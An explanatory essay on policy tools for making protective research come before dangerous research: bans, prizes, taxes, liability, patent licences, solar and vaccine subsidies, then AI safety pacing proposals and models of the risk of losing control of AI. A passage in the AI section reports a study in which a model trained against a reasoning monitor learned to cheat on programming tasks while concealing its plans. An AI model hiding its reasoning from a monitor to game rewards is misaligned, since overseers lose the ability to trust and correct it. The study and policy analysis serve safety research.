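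Mirror life needs the harder kind of ban. For a ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the chance of a breach would have to stay at about 0.1 percent a year. Chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. As long as that remains true, companies have less to gain from breaking this ban than from breaking the ones that worried Bostrom.

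## Paying for protective research to come first

Funders and governments can also leave dangerous research legal but change the reward for doing it. In the earlier example of two competing researchers, both start on the dangerous problem because solving it is worth 3 and solving the protective one is worth 1. The table extends that example to show the smallest payment or charge that would make both start on the protective problem instead.

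| Instrument | Smallest amount that works |
|---|---|
| Grant for starting on the protective problem | 0.66 to each researcher |
| Prize for protection, whenever it arrives | 2.33 |
| Prize for protection, only if it isn't late | 1.75 |
| Tax on the dangerous solution, whenever it arrives | 2.10 |
| Liability, only if the dangerous solution comes before protection | 2.63 |

A grant can be smaller than a prize because the researcher is certain to get the grant but may never win the prize. But with a grant, the funder has to pick people who can do the work and check that they do it. With a prize, the funder doesn't need to know who is capable, but has to define the winning result in advance.

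The prize can be a quarter smaller if the funder pays it only when protection arrives no later than the danger. A researcher who solved the dangerous problem first would then lose her chance at the prize. The drawback is that if the danger arrives first, the prize is gone when the world most needs protection.

An advance purchase commitment is a prize paid through sales. A buyer promises to pay a set price for a set number of doses of a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. The firm that makes the vaccine earns nothing unless it is good enough for people to use. The promise also protects the firm from a buyer who might push for a lower price once the factory is running.

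All these amounts depend on what else the researchers could have worked on, which Bryan and Lemus say policymakers need to know. The example also lets researchers switch problems freely. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies. They estimate that raising the price of natural gas enough to cover its climate damage would increase clean patenting by about a third. In the published version (2025), they find that most of this response comes from people who already work on clean energy. So a tax on a dangerous line of research may achieve little if hardly anybody works on the protective one. Virologists may be able to switch more easily, since someone who can make a virus more contagious probably knows a good deal that would help with a vaccine.

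### Two paths, one possibly harmful

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024; journal version 2025) compares bans, taxes and liability when nobody knows beforehand which technology is harmful. In its model, two versions of a technology, A and B, draw on the same fixed number of scientists. Each successful round of research adds Δ to a version's value. Each version also has a chance *μ*, at most one half, of doing harm *δ* wherever people use it, and they can find out whether it is harmful only by using it. The harm is at least as large as the benefit of one successful round but no larger than the benefit of two.

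Suppose that each success with a version adds 10 to its benefit, and that a harmful version does 12 in harm (both figures are invented). Scientists have succeeded once with version A, which turned out to be harmful, and haven't yet succeeded with version B. A now does more harm than good, but a second success would raise its benefit to 20, or 8 after subtracting the harm. A first success with B would be worth 10, minus any harm B did. If B has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, that comes to 6.4 on average. A planner would therefore put more than half of the scientists on A, even though she knows it is harmful.

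Gans calls this doubling down. In his model, it is the right choice when B is risky enough, which means that

*μ* > (*δ* − Δ) / *δ*.

With the figures above, B needs only a one-in-six chance of being harmful.

Doubling down leaves the harm from A at 12, and society accepts it because the benefits have grown. That might be sensible for an engine that pollutes a little, but a better method for making viruses contagious would also do more harm. Gans also considers a version of the model in which harm grows in proportion to quality, and there is then no reason to improve a harmful technology to make its harm acceptable.

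He ranks four ways of dealing with A once people know it is harmful. A ban on research is the worst, because firms keep using the harmful version they already have. A ban on use removes that version but also gives up the chance of a better one. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because firms stop using A unless it improves enough to be worth the tax.

Liability after the fact does at least as well as the tax. In the model, the government can tax a technology only after someone has shown that it is harmful, so firms treat the untested B as if it were safe. Under liability, a firm that chooses B must account for a 30 percent chance of paying for harm later.

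The advantage of liability over a tax therefore depends on what governments can tax. Gans shows that, under certain assumptions, taxing both versions according to their expected harm would give the best result. He sets this option aside because taxing a technology on suspicion would be difficult in practice. That is probably true of most technologies, though governments already require permits and insurance for some activities that have not yet hurt anyone.

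The ranking also applies only to moderate harm. If the harm were more than 20 in the example, even two successes wouldn't make A worth using, and Gans says this strengthens the case for bans. Most of the dangerous discoveries that matter here are that harmful. People also can't safely find out whether a technology is catastrophic by using it. Gans finds more reason for caution when research can reveal the harm before anyone uses the technology.

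### When nobody can pay for the harm

Gans assumes that a court can take no more than the technology has earned. In the two-researcher example, the dangerous solution earns 3 and causes harm of 4 if it comes first. Even with this limit, a researcher certain to lose the whole 3 would start on the protective problem.

Now suppose the dangerous solution has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm of 40. The average harm is still 4, but the researcher can still lose only 3, and only a tenth of the time, so her expected penalty is 0.3. If her rival is working on the dangerous problem, she expects 1.55 from joining in and 1.13 from starting on the protective problem, so she joins in.

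The law professor Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Noema's essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if a disaster would already bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it might be.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that courts could get round this by adding punitive damages for the risk when a system does a small amount of harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose an accident costing $10 million is a hundred times as likely as a catastrophe costing $100 billion. To make the company bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each small accident. A large company could pay that, but most biotechnology firms would go bankrupt. The method also works only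 if small accidents come first and the court can tell how much worse they might have been.

According to another article from the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability in one country could also drive development to others, where victims would find it hard to collect damages. Liability gives the virologist an even weaker incentive, because she has few assets and a court might not hold her responsible at all if a stranger misused her published method years later.

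### What a patent fee does

Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, show that raising the cost of a patent can push firms towards more ambitious projects, although it also makes them invest less overall.

Suppose a quick invention is worth 5 and an ambitious one, which takes two breakthroughs, is worth 12. With a fee of 1 per patent, a firm keeps 4 from the quick invention and 11 from the ambitious one. With a fee of 4, it keeps 1 from the quick invention and 8 from the ambitious one. The higher fee makes the ambitious invention eight times as profitable as the quick one, up from less than three times.

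The fee also affects when firms patent. If each breakthrough is worth 6, patenting them separately at the lower fee costs only 1 more than patenting them together, and a firm may well do that to keep a rival from patenting first. At the higher fee it costs 4 more, so the firm has a stronger reason to wait until it has both. Early patenting can stop a project halfway, because firms in the model give up on the second breakthrough if the first is already public and what remains is worth less than a quick invention.

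The best fee is sometimes zero. When the second breakthrough is valuable enough, firms will pursue it without a fee, and early patents help by letting rivals build on the first breakthrough. Research subsidies, like fees, favour ambitious projects. They raise investment, whereas fees lower it, but governments have to pay for them. The more a government subsidises research, the lower the fee it needs.

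Llambias and Murphy leave testing these predictions to later work, and their paper is not about safety. A higher fee would help put protection first if the choice were between a universal vaccine and a slightly better cough medicine. It would favour the dangerous discovery if that were the more ambitious one. A government could waive the fee for protective inventions, but would then have to decide which ones qualify. Later patents would also delay disclosure, so people who might work on a defence would hear of a dangerous invention later. The fee wouldn't influence the virologist, because scientists who publish without patenting don't pay it.

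### How governments made solar power cheap

Clean energy is the best-measured case of governments speeding up a substitute technology, and Sandbrink and colleagues use it as their model for changing when technologies arrive. Germany, Japan and other countries paid owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity, called a feed-in tariff. The United States gave a tax credit worth 30 percent of the cost of a solar installation. Chinese cities offered manufacturers cash, tax breaks and cheap land.

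Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, calculate that the cost of a solar panel fell from $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, adjusted for inflation. Panels became almost twice as efficient, manufacturers used less silicon, and the typical factory grew a thousandfold. Research lowered costs the most before 2001, and larger factories became nearly as important afterwards.

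Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the fall in solar panel costs to policies that enlarged the market. This assumes that private firms did half of the effective research, and did it because the market was growing. If private research had achieved nothing, which the researchers consider unlikely, the share would be about a third. Neither figure includes research that governments paid for directly, so the full contribution of policy was probably larger. Some of the fall was luck, because for years panel makers used silicon wafers that the computer chip industry had rejected, and benefited from what that industry had learned about making them.

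China's solar subsidies came later. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found 78 of them in 43 of the country's 358 cities, and compared these cities with others that had been developing similarly but never adopted a subsidy. Solar patenting rose by 64 percent in the subsidised cities, and production and exports also rose. World panel prices fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019, and in the paper's model the city subsidies account for about half of that fall.

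The model also suggests that subsidies for innovation did more good per dollar than those for production or installation. However, no city subsidised innovation without also subsidising production, so this finding depends more on the model than the other findings do.

These shares can't be added together, because they cover different years and overlapping causes. For example, Chinese factories grew partly by selling to subsidised customers in Europe. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates that without subsidies to buyers, the world would have installed 78 percent less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015. Ignoring the innovation that the subsidies encouraged lowers that estimate to 51 percent.

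German subsidies led solar manufacturers to innovate, and people installed more solar capacity as a result. Gerarden calculates that 86 percent of this extra capacity was outside Germany, so Germany received only a small part of the benefit of its spending. One country can therefore bring protective technology to everyone sooner, but it has little selfish reason to pay for it.

It may help that the countries involved didn't need the same motive. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* describes an export industry that local governments built before the financial crisis. The central government created a market at home only after several European governments had cut their subsidies. Local officials wanted growth, and cheaper protection against climate change was largely a by-product.

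The policies weren't especially efficient. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) found that German homeowners and landlords cared much less about future payments than immediate ones. A feed-in tariff spreads payments over many years, so the government could probably have persuaded the same people to install solar panels for less money by paying them at the start.

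None of these studies converts the fall in prices into years gained, which is the measure that matters for changing the order of discoveries. As a very rough guide, if prices had fallen half as fast each year since 2004, they would have reached their 2019 level in 2034. That would be a large change in timing, but solar power still arrived long after fossil fuels. Solar power also already worked and needed to become cheaper, whereas a universal vaccine still has to be discovered, and a guaranteed market doesn't provide the knowledge needed to make one.

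### Vaccines bought in advance

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors paid them extra on roughly the first fifth of the doses, doubling the price they received.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner than it did for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. But rotavirus vaccines had supply problems, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the commitment achieved.

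The commitment probably did little to change the order of discoveries. American children had been getting a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and improved versions were in late trials by 2007. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that much of the money went to two large companies for products they would have made anyway. The donors mainly paid for factories and low prices, which still shortens the time people go unprotected because the vaccine reaches them sooner.

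Covid-19 vaccines came closer to changing the order. Since the early 2010s, the American defence department's research agency had been funding vaccines made from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. By 2017, publicly funded scientists had learned how to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus. So when Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, much of the work was already done. The first volunteer got a dose about nine weeks later, and regulators authorised a vaccine that December.

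Governments used both grants and purchase commitments to pay for Covid-19 vaccines. Grants had funded the early research, when nobody could have said which vaccine to order. Purchase commitments came in 2020, when firms had a product in mind and needed a reason to build factories before the trials were over. That July, the American government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators authorised it.

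Grants are easier to take back than money promised in binding agreements. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The pneumococcal vaccine donors, by contrast, had signed such agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed the money.

### Giving credit to the runner-up

Money has less influence on scientists who mainly want credit, but journals can change how they award credit. Since 2018, the journal *PLOS Biology* has accepted papers from scooped scientists who submit within six months of their rival's publication, and doesn't count the lack of novelty against their papers. The journals of EMBO, a European organisation of biologists, ignore rival papers that appear after an author has submitted.

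In Hill and Stein's model, a smaller gap between first and second place gives scientists a reason to take longer. Nobody seems to have measured whether these policies lead scientists to do so. The effect is probably limited. In Hill and Stein's survey, the prospect of a rival shortened projects by six months, so a policy that removed all fear of being scooped might lengthen them by about that much. Most of the citation penalty came from the leading journals, so the policy would matter more if they adopted it.

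A journal reviews a registered report's question and methods before the scientist has results. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish whatever she finds. This gives her a claim to the work before she has finished it, much as the structural biologists' old custom did.

There is better evidence on the quality of registered reports than on haste. In a 2021 study, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 percent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. The 96 percent figure is too high to be believable, which suggests that ordinary papers leave out many failures. Also in 2021, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to assess registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher on rigour and about as well on novelty, though some of the difference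 may be because more careful scientists choose the format.

Neither reform distinguishes protective research from dangerous research. A six-month grace period would not help a virologist who waited ten years for a vaccine. Registered reports have more potential, because reviewers see the plan before anyone does the experiment. A journal could accept a risky plan on the condition that certain safeguards were ready first, and the scientist would keep her claim while she waited. However, she could avoid this condition by taking the work to another journal.

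### Gene drives and restrictive licences

A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread even if it does the animals some harm. Around 2013 the biologist Kevin Esvelt realised that CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, would make gene drives much easier to build. In an account Jason Crawford quotes in *Towards a philosophy of safety*, Esvelt says he worked through as many possible misuses as he could before telling even George Church, the senior scientist he worked with.

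In July 2014 Esvelt, Church and others published the idea of a CRISPR gene drive before they had built one. They included possible safeguards, such as a second drive that could overwrite the first, and called for public discussion. They then tested some safeguards in yeast. Meanwhile, two biologists in San Diego, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, had the same idea independently. They made it work in fruit flies and published the result in March 2015. So the proposed safeguards were published only about eight months before the first such drive in an insect. Later in 2015, members of both groups joined other scientists in recommending laboratory precautions.

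Esvelt did this without giving up credit. He got credit for both the idea and the safeguards, and publishing early reduced his risk of being scooped. This worked because he could think of safeguards quickly, and it would have been much harder if protection had needed ten years of research. By 2017 he had also come to regret suggesting that self-spreading drives could help with conservation, because new calculations showed that they would probably spread far beyond their target.

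Patents have since restricted some uses of gene drives. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds important CRISPR patents, licensed the tool to the seed company Monsanto for use in crops. The licence forbade Monsanto to make gene drives. It also ruled out work on tobacco products and sterile seeds, which farmers can't save and replant. Esvelt has suggested that patent holders could go further and require anyone working on gene drives to publish their plans before starting.

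So patents can sometimes help put protective research first, though they usually don't. Hopenhayn and Squintani argued that research is badly timed because nobody owns unsolved problems. Someone who owns a tool needed to solve a problem comes close to owning the problem, and can decide who works on it and when. For example, a licence could forbid gene drives only until somebody had tested a way to reverse them. The Broad Institute's licence forbids them without any such condition.

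This kind of control has gaps. It depends on the owner caring more about safety than about lost fees, and the Broad Institute may have lost little, since Monsanto had no evident plans for gene drives. The University of California and its partners hold rival CRISPR patents and can set their own terms. The early CRISPR patents will also expire in the 2030s. The Broad Institute lets universities use CRISPR for research without a commercial licence, so its terms for Monsanto don't stop an academic from building a gene drive, and somebody who wanted to do harm would ignore the patent.

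Licences also apply to companies that take no government money, which the American funding rules of July 2026 mostly don't cover. But the virologist's method might not require any patented tool, and if she patented the method herself, the patent would have to explain how to carry it out.

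## Doing AI safety research before building more capable AI

In AI, one company often does both the protective and the dangerous research on the same chips, whereas vaccines and methods for making viruses more dangerous can come from different laboratories. Capability research makes models more powerful, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, for example by revealing what happens inside them or by making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Both need a great deal of computing power, or compute, and so does serving customers.

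A company helps set the order of discoveries when it divides its chips between safety research and building more capable AI. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on research into controlling superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

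The question has become more urgent because AI does a growing share of AI research. Each stronger model helps build the next, so capability research speeds itself up.

### Why developers race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

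The two researchers in the earlier example ignored the harm because it fell on other people. An AI catastrophe would also harm the firm that caused it, but that may not stop firms from racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and otherwise earns its maker 10. The firm that builds it first can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Each of its rivals can expect −0.4 × 20, or −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it first than have a rival do so.

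In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all help under some conditions.

How close the race is also depends on how much developers share. Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* when most leading developers still described their latest work in public. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's only advantages are in chips and data. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the AI itself works. A developer with a year's lead can wait six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a developer that might be less careful. A close race also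 discourages safety methods that make an AI slower or weaker.

Bostrom also thought general openness would put research in a worse order. He guessed, reasonably, that it would speed up other AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway. But he thought openness about safety methods was probably good.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

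In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They called this "pacing the frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable models. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

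That plan relied on international agreement. In August the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four rules that the United States could adopt alone, starting with the easiest.

| Rule | Example | A weakness the group admits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause capability research | All compute serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Set minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is less useful |
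| Keep new models out of AI research for a while | Nine months | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
| Cap the risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Everything depends on the assessors' judgement |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators working within every leading company, then coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate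 with authoritarian ones.

A more specific sequel in November proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. The longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest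 of the research continues, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but his waiting period would gain less than half a year unless regulators lengthened it, which he would allow.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to delay is that rivals will catch up. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress depends on copying their models and methods. On that estimate, American companies could pause for roughly a year before losing their lead. The group adds that racing may not protect the lead, since American companies can't yet prevent a foreign government from stealing their models. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead.

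Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, not one, and so would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

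Neither government seemed eager in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei notes that since then the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and has advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

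Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. IFP, an American think tank, lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible losses. It would therefore support slowing AI only if the automation of AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk. Amodei feels this loss personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original date for the delayed training run, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety work as Anthropic defines it. The post is right that the public can't check this, though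 embedded evaluators could check some of it if Anthropic lets them.

More fundamentally, safety researchers may need stronger models to study. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that safety research can come too early to be useful. If so, doing all of it before building those models would waste much of the time gained.

### Learning first, then repeating the path

Gan's model of AI pacing, discussed earlier in connection with slowdowns, gives the fullest account of how these objections fit together. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company in the model uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

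The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is the capability of the best model, *v* is how fast capability is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is step risk. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard rate at any given capability and speed, so knowledge gained early protects everything that follows.

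A regulator wants to promise that the combined hazard rate from three companies will stay below about 4.9 percent a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create about 57 times the permitted hazard. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to bring it within the limit. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 months, longer than the permitted 12-month delay.

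The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a 12-month delay, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises.

"Learn-then-replay" is a way to keep them when research is somewhat more productive than that. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original 18-month path exactly with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent continues to go to safety research.

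If safety research is as productive as assumed, this plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, the plan just stays below the ceiling and leaves an 8 percent chance.

Customers get nothing for two and a half years but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, because compute grows so fast that most of that value comes near the end. The plan would be more expensive in practice than this suggests. In Gan's model, compute grows even when there are no customers, but a company without customers would struggle to quadruple its compute in a year. Someone else, presumably a government, would have to pay for the chips.

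A shorter first stage gives up less. The table compares plans at the full assumed productivity. Its second row comes from Gan's other paper, discussed below.

| Plan | Delay | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | None |
| Move compute from customers to safety | None | 51% | 11.5% of the first 18 months' value |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | 7.5 months | 8% | 4.1% over five years, about half over two |
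| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare compute on safety | 12 months | 2% | 13% over five years, everything over two |

### Where the numbers come from

All these risk estimates rest on judgements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of available delay come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the first two "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that good regulation might lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated that safety research would produce the same result if each month of it, at the usual 5 percent share, removed 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

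The model assumes that safety research works, so it can't be evidence that it does. It is useful for showing what follows if the assumption is right, and how much goes wrong if it isn't. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

Many people would also start from a lower estimate of the risk. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk reduces the possible gain, but it doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

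The model can also be used to test the worry that safety research needs more capable AI. Suppose the company can choose when to start a single 12-month pause, during which it moves its capability compute to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results never go out of date, the best time to start is immediately, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of early knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best time is about nine months in. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

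Doing safety research first therefore loses little, even on assumptions that favour waiting. But Gan's analysis starts with models that can already do all software engineering, while Amodei's complaint was about the much weaker models of 2023. The result is a reason to start safety research early in the dangerous period, but it doesn't show whether earlier safety research was worth doing.

### How a limit on risk can raise it

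A ceiling on the hazard rate doesn't guarantee safety, because it limits the risk per month but not the number of months. At the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month, 28 months carry as much total risk as the whole 18-month race at full speed.

A company slows down only briefly near the ceiling if it quickly learns from safety research how to make its models safer, but otherwise it waits for months with a dangerous model already in operation. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival would probably have overtaken the company by then.

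Gan compared several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Results varied most for the ceiling, which lowered the chance of catastrophe by as much as 74 percentage points and raised it by as much as 24. Temporarily keeping new models out of AI research had effects ranging from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety lowered the risk under all ten assumptions, by 15 to 71 points. An early pause that moved the freed compute to safety also lowered the risk under all ten.

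Minimum shares can also do harm. If safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the world would spend longer at each dangerous level. But they move compute into safety from the start, while the ceiling has no effect until the danger is already high.

The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal rule was a cap on risk, though it warned that governments and companies could abuse such a cap. By December, Lifland was instead recommending limits on the compute used for AI research. Compute limits seem the better choice for now, because an auditor can count chips but can't measure a monthly chance of catastrophe.

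### Taking the compute from customers

Safety research could also expand without slowing capability research if customers gave up some of their share of compute. The leader would then keep its whole lead over rivals. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that if customers give up services worth about two months of the 18, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent assuming a lower risk at full speed.

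The company should divert more resources from customer services to safety research early on, and less later. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and customers lose less by going without weaker models. Among the plans Gan tested that also slowed capability research, the best did less than one percentage point better for the same loss of services.

That comparison depends on whether the chips used for capability research can all switch to serving customers once the research is finished. If they can, customers lose a lot from each month of delay, so taking compute from them now does less harm. If they can't, delay does little harm, and some compute should come from capability research too.

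The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, because a small cut to such a large share causes hardly any delay. According to Gan, one leading company's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should take compute for safety from capability research, even if that delays its models.

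Either way, a 51 percent chance of losing control of AI is still terrible. The plans in the table that do much better all delay capability research.

### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

These plans assume that companies can distinguish safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both. It also expects regulators to find it very hard to tell the two apart, because companies know much more about the work than regulators do.

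The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it in 2017 to give AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make a model whose answers people preferred to those of a model over 100 times larger, and then to train ChatGPT. The technique made models better behaved and much more useful, and ChatGPT's success intensified the race to build more capable AI.

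More recent studies have found that safety training can make an AI either more or less capable. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read an AI's written reasoning and penalise plans to cheat on programming tasks. A moderate amount of this training made the AI both more honest and more capable, since it had to solve the problems properly. Too much of it taught the AI to cheat without revealing its plans. Also in 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning, an effect they called a "safety tax".

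These results cover particular techniques and don't measure how much a whole safety programme speeds up capability research. The AI Futures Project had to assume a figure for its forecasts. It supposed that using 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent directly for capability research. Its rules would officially leave only 5 percent for capability research, so the contribution from safety research would double the effective amount. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, capability would advance about 41 percent faster than with the official 5 percent alone.

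To discourage companies from using their safety compute for capability research, the group would require them to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that misused the compute would then pay for research that also benefited every competitor. The group would first set the minimum for safety compute at about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies misused all of it, and raise it if this worked.

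This is a clever way to avoid classifying research, but Bostrom's analysis of openness makes one drawback clear. Any capability advance that came out of safety work would reach every rival at once, including foreign ones, and make the race closer. Companies might also avoid testing their best methods on the safety compute for fear of revealing them, which the group concedes would make the research less useful.

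The overlap between safety and capability research also matters for regulation. Gan finds that a regulator who fixes the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works loses little by doing so, unless safety work also advances capability. If it does, the loss from the same rule can be much larger or smaller than expected, so it is worth learning about the overlap before setting the shares.

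### Letting defenders go first

Sometimes a company can build a dangerous AI model and still let protective work come first by controlling who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. It withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

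Attackers and defenders use the same skill, since both have to find flaws in software. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it, which stops an attacker with the same model from using it. But the repair protects people only after they install it, which can take much longer than writing it.

How much defenders gain from early access to a new model depends on what the model is good at. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also need to exploit them. If a new model were much better at exploiting flaws but little better at finding them, early access would help defenders less. It would still help them decide which repairs are urgent, because the model could show how an attack would work.

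In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So defenders had a head start of about two months. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This is some evidence that a company will give up part of its lead to put protection first, though the figures are Anthropic's own.

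Nobody has shown how many attacks the programme prevented, and Anthropic chose who counted as a defender. The approach also suits software unusually well, because a few months' head start is enough to repair many programs. It would rarely be enough to develop and test a vaccine, and Amodei warned in June that biological risks might soon follow those from hacking.

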